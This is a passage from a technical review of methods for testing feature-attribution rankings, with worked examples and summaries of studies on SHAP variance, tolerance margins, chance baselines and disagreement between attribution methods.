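In the running example, τ for the reference is 0.38/100 = 0.0038. B and C differ by 0.01, so they stay separate and the rule makes no difference. Raising the threshold to 3% of the range would tie B with C at an average rank of 2.5 and E with F at 5.5. The paper sets the threshold separately for each method's scores. At 3%, Method 1's scores would form the same groups as the reference and Method 2's would form none. The footrule, which was 2 for both methods, would become 0 for Method 1 and 4 for Method 2.

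Part of that increase for Method 2 is unwarranted. Method 2 puts E ahead of F, as the reference scores do, but each feature now counts as half a place off because the reference groups them. The tolerant prefix avoids this problem because it compares pairs directly and accepts either order for a near-tie.

Defining the threshold as a percentage of the range also makes it sensitive to a single extreme score. If A's reference score were 4.00 instead of 0.40, the 1% threshold would rise to about 0.04, and B and C would form a group even though their own scores had not changed.

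A top-k list can also mislead when the cut splits a group. In one experiment in the paper, a model predicted the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, and all four attribution methods gave their highest score to the column with past finishing positions. One of them, Mask Learning, searches for a small set of columns that preserves the model's predictions, and it gave several columns the maximum score of 1.0. Alphabetical tie-breaking put past finishing positions fourth in its ranking, so a top-three list would have left that column out. A tester can avoid this by moving the cut to the edge of the group.

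### Margins from sampling error

The margins so far were chosen by judgement, but a tester can also derive a margin from the uncertainty in the scores. Many attribution scores are averages over random samples, so the gap between two features' scores may be smaller than the sampling error.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, by Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker, provides tests for whether a ranking could be due to sampling error. The tests assume that each estimated score is roughly normally distributed around its true value, and that the errors for different features are independent. The ranking test starts with the highest-scoring feature and calculates a p-value against each of the others, allowing for the possibility that the feature came first by luck. If every p-value is at most α, the error rate that the user accepts, the test certifies first place and moves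 on to second. It continues down the ranking until it reaches a place it can't certify. With probability at least 1 − α, all the certified places are correct.

A separate test certifies only the top-k set. It compares each feature in the set with each feature outside it and ignores the order within the set. It could therefore certify A, B and C as the top three even if the order of B and C remained uncertain.

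When the next feature down is the hardest to rule out, the ranking test reduces to a simple condition. Feature i ranks above feature j if

(φᵢ − φⱼ) / √(σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ) > z

Here φ is the estimated score, σ is the standard deviation of a single sample, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. If both features have the same number of samples, solving for n gives

n = z² (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

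The number of samples needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap. Suppose the reference scores in the running example are estimates, and a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.5 for every feature. Certifying that C ranks above D would take about 60 samples per feature, and certifying that B ranks above C would take about 19,200.

Solving the same condition for the gap gives a margin, δ. With 1,000 samples per feature, the smallest gap the test can confirm is 1.96 × √(0.5/1,000), or about 0.044. With δ = 0.044, a tester would accept either order of B and C but would still count Method 2's swap of C and D as an error.

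This margin depends on how well the tester knows the order, not on whether the order matters. With 100,000 samples, it would shrink to 0.0044, and ranking C above B would become a certified error, though a tiny one. A user who doesn't care about a difference of 0.01 therefore needs a margin based on that judgement, however many samples the tester uses.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets. For 30 inputs from each dataset, they estimated Shapley values 50 times with each of two sampling methods. They counted an error whenever a certified rank or set differed from the most common result across the runs. No input's error rate exceeded α in any of the 60 combinations of dataset, sampling method, test and α.

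Runs that certified nothing counted as free of errors, so low error rates don't show that the tests certify much. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, the median number of certified ranks was one at the strictest setting and two at α = 0.2. At α = 0.05, the tests failed to certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. The top feature may still have been correct in those cases, but an evaluator who used such a ranking as a reference could mark methods wrong because of noise.

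More sampling can help, but repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds raises the error rate. The paper offers two ways to avoid this. StableSHAP discards the old samples for a pair it can't order and draws new ones, using the formula above to decide how many. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a stricter test that remains valid under repeated checks. Within its sample budget, SPRT-SHAP certified the top-five set in all ten combinations of dataset and α, but an ordered top five in only one. A tester who needs only the set can therefore save a lot of computation.

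The paper also mentions an earlier algorithm by Kariyappa and colleagues (2024), which guarantees a top-k set only up to a margin ε. The set may include a wrong feature if that feature's score is within ε of the true top k. In the running example with k = 2 and ε = 0.01, both {A, B} and {A, C} would be acceptable.

### Score intervals for tree models

Even exactly calculated Shapley values are somewhat uncertain, because the model depends on limited training data. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) express this uncertainty as an interval for each SHAP score.

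A decision tree sorts each input into one of its leaves, and the leaf's output is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. Zhu and colleagues ask what would happen if a few more examples with unknown labels arrived. If a leaf has N training examples, n of them in the target class, then adding m unlabelled examples could give any output between

n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m)

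For a leaf with 20 target examples out of 60, one extra example gives an output range from 20/61 to 21/61, or 0.328 to 0.344. The tree's structure stays fixed, so each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, and its lowest and highest possible values are easy to find. The user chooses only the total number of extra examples, s. A pessimistic version places them in the leaves where they would change the score most, and an averaging version assumes they fall at random.

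They illustrate the intervals with a decision tree that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. The table shows the three highest absolute SHAP scores for a patient the tree classifies as non-diabetic, with s = 2.

| Feature | SHAP score | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
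| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |

The pessimistic intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so they don't show which feature ranks first. Both lie well above the interval for age, so these two features are clearly the top two. The averaging intervals rank glucose first.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the overlap that either feature could be the most important, but overlapping intervals don't prove that the order can change. The extra examples that raise one score may raise the other too. Suppose B and C score 0.30 and 0.28 under one placement of the examples, and 0.26 and 0.24 under another. Their intervals overlap, yet B is ahead by 0.02 both times. Zhu and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend calculating an interval for the difference between the two scores, but they use separate intervals in their experiments because these are simpler. Separate intervals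 establish the order correctly when they don't overlap, but they leave more pairs undecided than necessary.

To check the intervals against retraining, they trained each model 100 more times on random resamples of the data and recorded the range of each SHAP score. Features with wider intervals also tended to have scores that varied more between the retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests on four datasets, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. A rank correlation shows whether the method identifies the less stable features, not whether its intervals are wide enough. The intervals may well be too narrow, because retraining can change a tree's structure as well as the outputs of its leaves.

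Choosing s, like choosing δ, is a judgement. Zhu and colleagues suggest increasing s from zero and tracking the share of inputs whose top-k set stays secure. This curve shows how much uncertainty a ranking can withstand, but the tester still has to decide how much to require.

### Agreement among nearly equally accurate models

Models with very different structures can fit the same data about equally well. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) consider every model of a given type whose prediction error is below a chosen limit. They rank one feature as more important than another only if all these models agree. Otherwise, they leave the two unordered.

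The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. The accepted rankings are transitive because if every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model also ranks A above C. The unranked pairs need not be transitive, but this isn't a problem because the tester doesn't have to group unranked features together.

Averaging attributions across models can mislead. In a small experiment, Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on synthetic data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, play identical roles. For an input where both features had the same value, four networks ranked x₂ higher and one ranked x₁ higher. The average attributions were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which wrongly suggests that x₂ matters more. The network that ranked x₁ higher was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no good reason to discount it. The partial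 order leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered and puts both above a third feature, which all five networks ranked below them.

Allowing more prediction error brings in more models and more disagreement among them. To measure this effect, Laberge and colleagues calculate the share of possible statements on which all the models agree. For d features, each input has d possible statements about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and d(d − 1)/2 about which of two features matters more. With 15 features, that makes 120 statements per input. As the allowed error rises, the share of agreed statements stays the same or falls. If the limit is too low, the tester ignores good models that disagree, but if it is too high, no method can fail because there are no agreed statements left to contradict.

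One study compared models that predict the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features, allowing each up to 200 dollars more error than the best-fitting model. Raising this limit admits more models, so there are fewer statements about feature importance on which they all agree. The study plotted the number of these statements against the limit and chose a bend in the curve, where a slightly higher limit would not remove many more. For one expensive house, all the models agreed that overall quality mattered most, but they disagreed about the order of the next three features, which were first-floor size, garage size and the lack of a second floor.

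The 200-dollar margin, which Laberge and colleagues call negligible for houses that cost between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars, limits error over the whole dataset. Individual predictions varied far more, ranging from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000. A small margin on model error can therefore let in models that make very different predictions for the same input.

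Which statements survive also depends on the type of model the tester considers. Laberge and colleagues compared three versions of the house-price model with similar test errors and chose the one whose statements survived best. Those statements did not have to hold for models of the other two versions. Requiring agreement across all three would have been a stricter test.

In another case, even a small margin undermined a conclusion about race. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and used them to examine why a 22-year-old Black defendant had received a higher score than a 54-year-old white defendant. In the best-fitting model, both age and race contributed to the difference. Among models with up to 2% more error, age always contributed most, but some models gave race the opposite effect. The analysis doesn't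 show what COMPAS itself does, because the imitations used only a few of its inputs.

A tester who uses a partial order as the reference checks only the pairs on which the models agree. Suppose all the accurate models in the running example put C above D but disagree about B and C. Method 1's swap of B and C would then no longer count as an error, but Method 2's swap of C and D still would. This approach suits a tester interested in what predicts default in general, but not one testing attributions of a single deployed model, which may itself use B more than C.

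### Thresholds on image attributions

Tests on images often use a threshold instead of a margin. The tester keeps the highest-scoring pixels, treats them all as equally important and ignores the rest. Like a margin, this removes small differences among the top pixels, but any top-k cut also turns a small difference at the threshold into a large one.

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared thresholded measures with continuous ones, which use the scores themselves. They tested four attribution methods on computer-generated 2D and 3D shapes, brain MRI images and chest CT scans. For each dataset, they represented the correct location as a region, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They used four measures to assess how well each attribution matched each representation. The main thresholded results used the top 10% of pixels.

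For each attribution method, the four ground-truth representations were ranked by how well the method scored on them, once with continuous measures and once with thresholded ones. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 for the 2D shapes, 0.42 for both the 3D shapes and the MRI images, and −0.17 for the CT scans. Because these figures compare rankings of the representations, a tau of 0.67 doesn't mean that thresholding left the ranking of the attribution methods mostly intact.

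The scores behind these figures can be used to compare the methods, and the table shows which had the highest average score against the region. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of important areas, and Guided Grad-CAM combines that map with pixel-level gradients.

| Dataset | Tau between orderings of representations | Best method, continuous | Best method, thresholded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D shapes | 0.67 | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
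| 3D shapes | 0.42 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Brain MRI | 0.42 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | Plain gradients | Plain gradients |

The best method changed on two of the four datasets. On the MRI images, Grad-CAM replaced Guided Grad-CAM as the best method for all four representations. The best method stayed the same on the CT scans, even though the ordering of representations changed most there, so the tau values are a poor predictor of whether thresholding changes the choice of method.

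The threshold may not be the only cause of these changes, because some of the measures differ in other ways. For example, the thresholded distance measure uses the largest mismatch in either direction between the attribution and the correct location, while the continuous version averages distances in only one direction.

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. The distance measure was the most sensitive. A measure that checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the correct location hardly changed, because that pixel is the same at every threshold. Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable the results are across thresholds, for much the same reason that a tester should report the whole curve over δ.

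## Chance levels and variation between runs

Method 2 has a feature agreement of 2/3 at k = 3, but half of all random rankings score at least that high. A tester therefore needs to know how random rankings score on each measure, and also how much a method's score varies between runs.

### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking of six features is equally likely to be any of the 6! = 720 possible orders. Each of the reference's top three features has a 3/6 chance of being in the random top three, so the expected feature agreement is 0.5. For the top k of n features, it is k/n. Of the 20 possible top-three sets, one shares all three features with the reference, nine share two, nine share one and one shares none. A random ranking therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the reference's top-three set, as Method 1 did.

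If the six features are ranked at random, the chances that the first 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 features match the reference are 1/6, 1/30, 1/120, 1/360, 1/720 and 1/720. The last two are equal because a ranking with the first five features right must also have the sixth right. The expected length of the common prefix is the sum of these chances, 0.21. The expected Kendall's tau is 0, because each pair of features is as likely to be discordant as concordant.

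A tolerance margin makes a perfect score easier to get by luck. At δ = 0, only 1 of the 720 possible orders, the reference order itself, has a perfect tolerant prefix. At δ = 0.02, B and C can swap and so can E and F, so 2 × 2 = 4 orders have one.

At δ = 0.20, the only remaining restrictions are that E and F must come after A, B and C, and that D must come after A. If D is left out, A can be first, second or third, with four orders of the other features in each case. D can then be added in five, four or three places, respectively, so 4 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 48 of the 720 possible orders (6.7%) meet both restrictions.

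### Rescaling a score

To put chance at 0 and perfection at 1, a tester can calculate

rescaled score = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

A negative result means worse than chance. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, applied this formula to the number of features that two selected sets share. When she compared ten random orders, the rescaled score stayed near zero at every k. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number in at least one of the sets, rose with k.

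| Measure | Random ranking | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 1, rescaled | Method 2, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Common prefix | 0.214 | 1 | 2 | 0.136 | 0.309 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.781 | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.795 | 0.877 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

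Rescaling for chance changes the interpretation of rank-biased overlap the most, because a random ranking of six features scores 0.781. Rescaled pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's tau.

Rescaling helps when k or the number of features varies, but it doesn't change which method is ahead on a given measure. With five features out of seven, as in the COMPAS comparison, chance agreement is 0.71, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.30 after rescaling. For the Jaccard index, *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) approximates the chance level as k/(2n − k). This gives 0.333 for three features out of six, where the exact value is 0.365, so it is better to calculate the exact value by counting the cases when there are so few features.

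A uniformly random order is only one possible definition of "chance", and it can be far too easy to beat. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) stress in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that the choice of random model changes what the rescaled score means.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on synthetic images with known important pixels, and compared them with random scores and with edge-detection filters that don't use the model. One of the filters outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on two of the four tasks when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. For loan applicants, a similarly demanding baseline would be the average of other applicants' reference rankings, used unchanged for everyone. A method that can't beat this baseline provides no additional information about the individual applicant, even if it easily beats a random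 order.

### Why runs differ

Kernel SHAP usually examines only some of the possible feature sets. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran it 20 times on one input, with a limit of 200 sets per run. The features that got non-zero scores in all 20 runs made up 74% of those that got a non-zero score in any run. This figure can fall but not rise as runs are added, so it isn't comparable with an average over pairs of runs. The paper gives the random choice of feature sets as the likely main cause of the variation.

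The choice of background data is a second source of variation. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) drew 100 background samples of each size and found that the rankings fluctuated less with 1,000 rows than with 100. The top and bottom ranks were more stable than the middle ones. Heuss and colleagues found no such effect when they increased the background for RankingSHAP's reference from 5 to 100 rows.

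Their reference scores still had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs, which they accepted because the top five scores were usually above 0.1. If the running example's reference scores had independent, normally distributed errors of this size, B and C would swap ranks in about 24% of runs, while C and D would almost never swap. Averaging three runs, as Heuss and colleagues did, would reduce the 24% to about 11%.

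Retraining the model can also change the ranking. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from different training runs on elite football data had an average Spearman correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested another type of explanation and found that retraining the model changed the importance scores much more than rerunning the explainer did.

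Retrained models may use different features, so variation in their attributions isn't necessarily error in the attribution method. A tester who wants to explain one deployed model should therefore keep that model fixed.

### What agreement between reruns can show

If a method's runs differ from each other about as much as they differ from the reference, noise may explain most of the mismatch. When the runs are independent and the reference is fixed, the average squared L2 distance between a run and the reference is exactly the noise plus the squared error of the method's long-run average. The average squared L2 distance between two runs is twice the noise, since both runs contain it.

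Suppose Method 2's average squared distance from the reference is 0.035, and the average squared distance between two of its runs is 0.010. Each run contributes half of that 0.010, so noise accounts for 0.005 of the 0.035, or 14%, and more sampling can't remove the other 86%.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, similarly used reruns to check whether a change in an explanation was real. Patel trained a random forest to predict income, then rounded people's ages to a few values before passing them to the model. In all six versions of the rounding, Kernel SHAP's score for age changed more than it did when Kernel SHAP was rerun on the original data. For LIME, this was true in only two of the six, and without the reruns, the changes in the other four would have looked like effects of rounding.

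A method's rankings can agree with the reference more often than with each other, so agreement between reruns is not an upper limit on the method's score against the reference. Suppose the reference ranks A first, and the method ranks A first in 80% of runs and B first in the rest. Each run matches the reference's top feature 80% of the time, but two runs match each other only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement between runs is lower because both runs are noisy, while an exact reference has no noise.

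For correlations between scores, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the approximate limit

r_max = √(r_method × r_reference)

where each r on the right is the correlation between repeated measurements. If a method's reruns correlate at 0.81, its correlation with an exact reference can reach 0.90. If the reference's reruns also correlate at only 0.81, the limit falls to 0.81. Neuroscientists compare models with noisy brain recordings in much the same way, and Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that researchers often mistake the repeat correlation itself for the limit. They also found that existing estimates of the limit can be too low.

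The formula assumes independent noise, so it fails if the method and the reference share a background sample and therefore some of the same errors. It also doesn't apply to measures such as the common prefix. Rerun agreement is a useful guide to the amount of noise, but a score above it doesn't mean something has gone wrong, and high rerun agreement doesn't mean the method is close to the reference.

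### Explanation multiplicity in SHAP

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They ran two versions of SHAP, with four ways of choosing the background data and usually 100 background rows. In one set of runs they changed the background seed with the model fixed, and in another they retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed. For each input, five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare.

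For each pair, they calculated the L2 distance, the top-three Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) and 1 minus rank-biased overlap. They then counted how many pairs exceeded a threshold derived from a random model.

For L2, the random model divides a total score of 0.4 among the features, with most of it going to a leading group. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. For rankings, the random model is the Mallows model, which produces noisy copies of one central order. Each pair of features that a ranking puts in the opposite order to the central one multiplies that ranking's probability by q, which is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. At q = 1 all orders would be equally likely, but these lower values favor rankings close to the central order, which makes the standard much stricter than a random ranking.

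The table gives their results for Kernel SHAP with randomly chosen background rows on a fixed FT-Transformer. GMSC stands for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs over the L2 threshold | Pairs over the top-three threshold | Pairs with different top features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
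| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% | Not given |
| GMSC | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that L2 distance can make unstable attributions look stable. Near-ties make this plausible, but the thresholds exaggerate the contrast between L2 distance and top-three agreement. Their formula puts the lowest L2 threshold at about 0.125 for ten features and 0.116 for six. If the running example's scores added up to 0.4 instead of 1, Method 2's distance from the reference would be 0.075, well below the threshold, so it would pass despite its wrong top three. The top-three threshold is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it.

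The last column, which needs no threshold, shows that two runs on the same model and applicant named different top features 42.9% of the time on GMSC. When the number of background rows increased from 100 to 1,600, the share of pairs of runs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than changing the background on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. So a tester can't assume either source is negligible.

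Feature rankings could also vary between runs when the model's prediction was confident. For one German Credit applicant, the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit, but no two of the five runs had the same top three features, and credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. This was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

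Summarising the background data as a small set of K-Means cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs, because every run used nearly the same substitute for the data. But the resulting explanations could be far from those calculated with the full training data as background. With K-Means, the decision tree's top three features on GMSC differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random background rows. Comparisons for some neural networks are less reliable because the sampled and reference runs seem to have explained slightly different outputs, but that doesn't explain the K-Means result for the tree.

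### Comparing two methods

To compare two methods, a tester should score both on the same instances and calculate the difference for each instance. Some instances are hard for both methods, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains the gain with the variance of the average difference over n instances:

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance) / n

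Suppose two methods are scored on the same 100 instances, and one leads by 0.04 on average. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, the 95% interval on the lead is 0.04 ± 0.025, which excludes zero. Treating the scores as unrelated samples would give 0.04 ± 0.055, which includes zero. For the same reason, an overlap between two methods' separate intervals doesn't show that the methods are equally good. In *The Commercial Tax* (2026), which compares retrieval systems, one system's interval overlapped the leader's, yet the paired test gave p = 0.0003.

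A bootstrap gives the interval without assuming a particular distribution. The tester draws n instances at random with replacement, keeps both methods' scores for each instance together, and calculates the average difference. *Lost in the Request* (2026) repeats this 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval. If each method has several runs per instance, the tester should resample whole instances, as Patel did, because runs on the same instance aren't independent.

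The bootstrap gives p-values that are too small when the score is pass or fail and the methods differ on only a few instances. Suppose two methods differ on five of 200 instances, all in favour of the same method. The bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.013. The exact McNemar test uses only those five instances, and its p-value is the probability that five fair coin flips all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063.

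The average can also hide how a method fails. Suppose two more methods choose three reasons for each of nine loan applicants, and the tester counts how many match the reference's top three.

| Correct reasons | Applicants, Method 3 | Applicants, Method 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average feature agreement | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Method 3 gets one of the three reasons wrong for every applicant, while Method 4 gets all three right for six applicants and all three wrong for the other three. With six features, a random ranking gets all three wrong only 5% of the time, so three such failures among nine applicants suggest a systematic fault, such as sorting by signed scores when the output is below average. That fault might be easy to fix, but a tester who looked only at the averages would miss it.

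Testing five values of k, four margins and three measures gives up to 60 comparisons. If the methods are equally good, about three of the 60 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, the next at most 0.05/59, and so on until one fails. It remains valid when the comparisons are related, as they are here because they use the same instances.

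A two-sided bootstrap p-value can't be smaller than about 2 divided by the number of resamples, so 2,000 resamples are too few to meet the first requirement, but 10,000 could be enough. The tester can avoid most of this problem by fixing one k, one margin and one measure in advance and treating the other combinations as exploratory.

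## Agreement among methods when no reference exists

Most deployed models have no reference ranking. A tester can still run several attribution methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence for the shared ranking if the methods tend to make the same mistakes.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues introduced the term "disagreement problem" in 2022 for cases where attribution methods conflict and the user has to decide which to trust. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

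Twenty-one interviewees looked at which features ranked highest, 19 at the direction of each contribution, 18 at the order of the top features and 16 at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. They counted a mismatch in any of these as disagreement, and Krishna and colleagues based their six agreement measures on these answers.

The researchers then applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because Kernel SHAP covered all 128 subsets of the seven features, and the researchers increased the number of samples for the other sampling methods until the scores settled.

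Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely, as did integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is likely because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two estimate contributions.

On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on the size of the units being scored. This comparison can't establish that, because the methods differed as well as the units.

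Another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, took part in a survey on how people resolve disagreements between methods. Each saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. They mostly gave one of three reasons: the method had better theory or was more recent (33%), the attribution matched their intuition (32%), or LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

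None of these reasons involves checking the model. People who choose by intuition favour plausible attributions, and this can hide a fault. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and said this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that attribution because it looked wrong might have missed the bias.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measures such as fidelity, which test an attribution by changing the model's input. The 86% of responses described in the paper's summary as showing arbitrary rules or no solution came from only 12 people.

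### From agreement to correctness

Suppose two methods each rank the correct feature first for 70% of inputs, and there are five wrong features they could choose instead. If their errors are independent and spread evenly, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both choose the same wrong feature with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/5 = 0.018. They therefore agree with probability 0.508, and when they agree, their shared choice is correct with probability 0.49/0.508 = 0.96.

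If the methods share all their errors, they always agree, but their answer is correct only 70% of the time, so the second method adds nothing. The table includes two cases in between.

| Relation between the errors | How often the methods agree | How often the agreed answer is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, spread over five wrong features | 51% | 96% |
| Independent, but always on the same wrong feature | 58% | 84% |
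| One method copies the other for a random half of inputs | 75% | 79% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 70% |

In this example, the methods agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. A high rate of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without a reference to show how accurate the methods are. Two independent methods with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of inputs, and nearly all their agreed answers would be correct. Two methods with 70% accuracy would also agree on about 90% of inputs if one copied the other about 80% of the time, but only 73% of their agreed answers would be correct.

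In the extreme case, two programs that ignore the model and list its features alphabetically agree perfectly.

Attribution methods are seldom independent, because many share parts of their calculations. Sarpong and Commey list several that coincide under certain conditions. For example, one version of DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input, approaches integrated gradients as the steps between the two inputs become small. Agreement between these two methods may therefore be due entirely to their mathematical similarity.

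The same problem arises when people consult several advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites research on "correlation neglect", the mistake of treating related sources as independent, and on unanimity as evidence of a systematic failure.

### Four methods on relational databases

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* shows how methods with a common component can agree. It tested four attribution methods on models that make predictions from relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Each of the four databases had one classification task and one regression task, in which the model predicts a number.

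| Database | Tables | Columns | Classification task | Regression task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical trials | 15 | 140 | Whether a trial achieves its main outcome | Number of patients with severe adverse events |
| Physics papers | 6 | 21 | Whether a paper gets a citation within six months | Number of papers an author publishes within six months |
| Formula 1 | 9 | 67 | Whether a driver fails to finish a race within a month | Average finishing position over two months |
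| Event app | 5 | 128 | Whether a user attends a future event | Number of events a user accepts or might attend within a week |

For each task, the researchers trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked rows, and a transformer that works on the same links. They scored the columns with single-column ablation, mask learning, Kernel SHAP with 3,000 sets of columns, and Monte Carlo Shapley, which estimates Shapley values by adding the columns in many random orders. Mask learning gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 as its score and adjusts all the weights together.

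On the regression tasks, single-column ablation and the two Shapley methods produced similar rankings, while mask learning often produced different ones. Agreement was much lower on the classification tasks, and it depended more on the type of task than on the type of model.

The paper also reports that agreement on the regression tasks grew as k increased, but chance probably accounts for part of this. On the top-k footrule, the measure the paper used, two random rankings have a similarity of about 0.19 when k is 20% of the columns and about 0.67 when k includes all of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between regression and classification, because that gap appeared at every k. One possible cause is that a predicted probability levels off near 0 and 1. The effect of removing a column then depends on which others are already missing, and ablation and Shapley values treat that dependence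 differently.

Single-column ablation's median run was 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP's, which was a median of 37 times faster than Monte Carlo Shapley's. The paper concludes that ablation can often replace Shapley values and take much less computing time. This conclusion doesn't require any of the rankings to be correct. A company that has already decided to use Shapley values can check on a few models that ablation gives the same ranking, and then use ablation instead.

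Single-column ablation and both Shapley methods produced similar rankings, but they also removed columns in the same way, replacing numbers, dates and text with the column's average and categories with the most frequent value. If this replacement distorts one of the rankings, it can distort all three, so their similarity should not be counted as three independent confirmations of the same answer.

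Suppose a column contains only the values 0 and 2, and the model gives the same output for both. The column's average is 1, a value that never occurred in training, and the model gives a very different output there. Replacing the column with its average changes every prediction, so all three methods that use this replacement could rank the column highly even though its real values make no difference. Mask learning draws its replacement values from the real data, so it could correctly give the column a weight near zero, and the majority would be wrong.

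That doesn't mean mask learning was right in the experiments. It differs from the other methods in its replacement values and also in its aim, which is to find a set of columns that is sufficient as a group. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The fidelity tests don't resolve the question either, because they used the same replacement values as the three similar methods and could share the same fault. They also failed to distinguish some quite different rankings. When the transformer predicted adverse events in clinical trials, the rankings from Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of only 0.68 at k = 20% of the columns, but their fidelity was nearly equal. Two different sets of columns can carry much the same information, so a model may perform about as well with either.

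A disagreement between the two Shapley methods was more informative, because both estimate the same values. Their rankings differed on three of the eight tasks, and on two of those three, they differed for both types of model. The scores from each method had stopped changing much, so the researchers attribute the disagreement to the different ways of estimating. But two methods that converge on the same values must eventually agree, so at least one was still slightly off, perhaps only for columns with nearly equal scores.

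### Combining methods into one ranking

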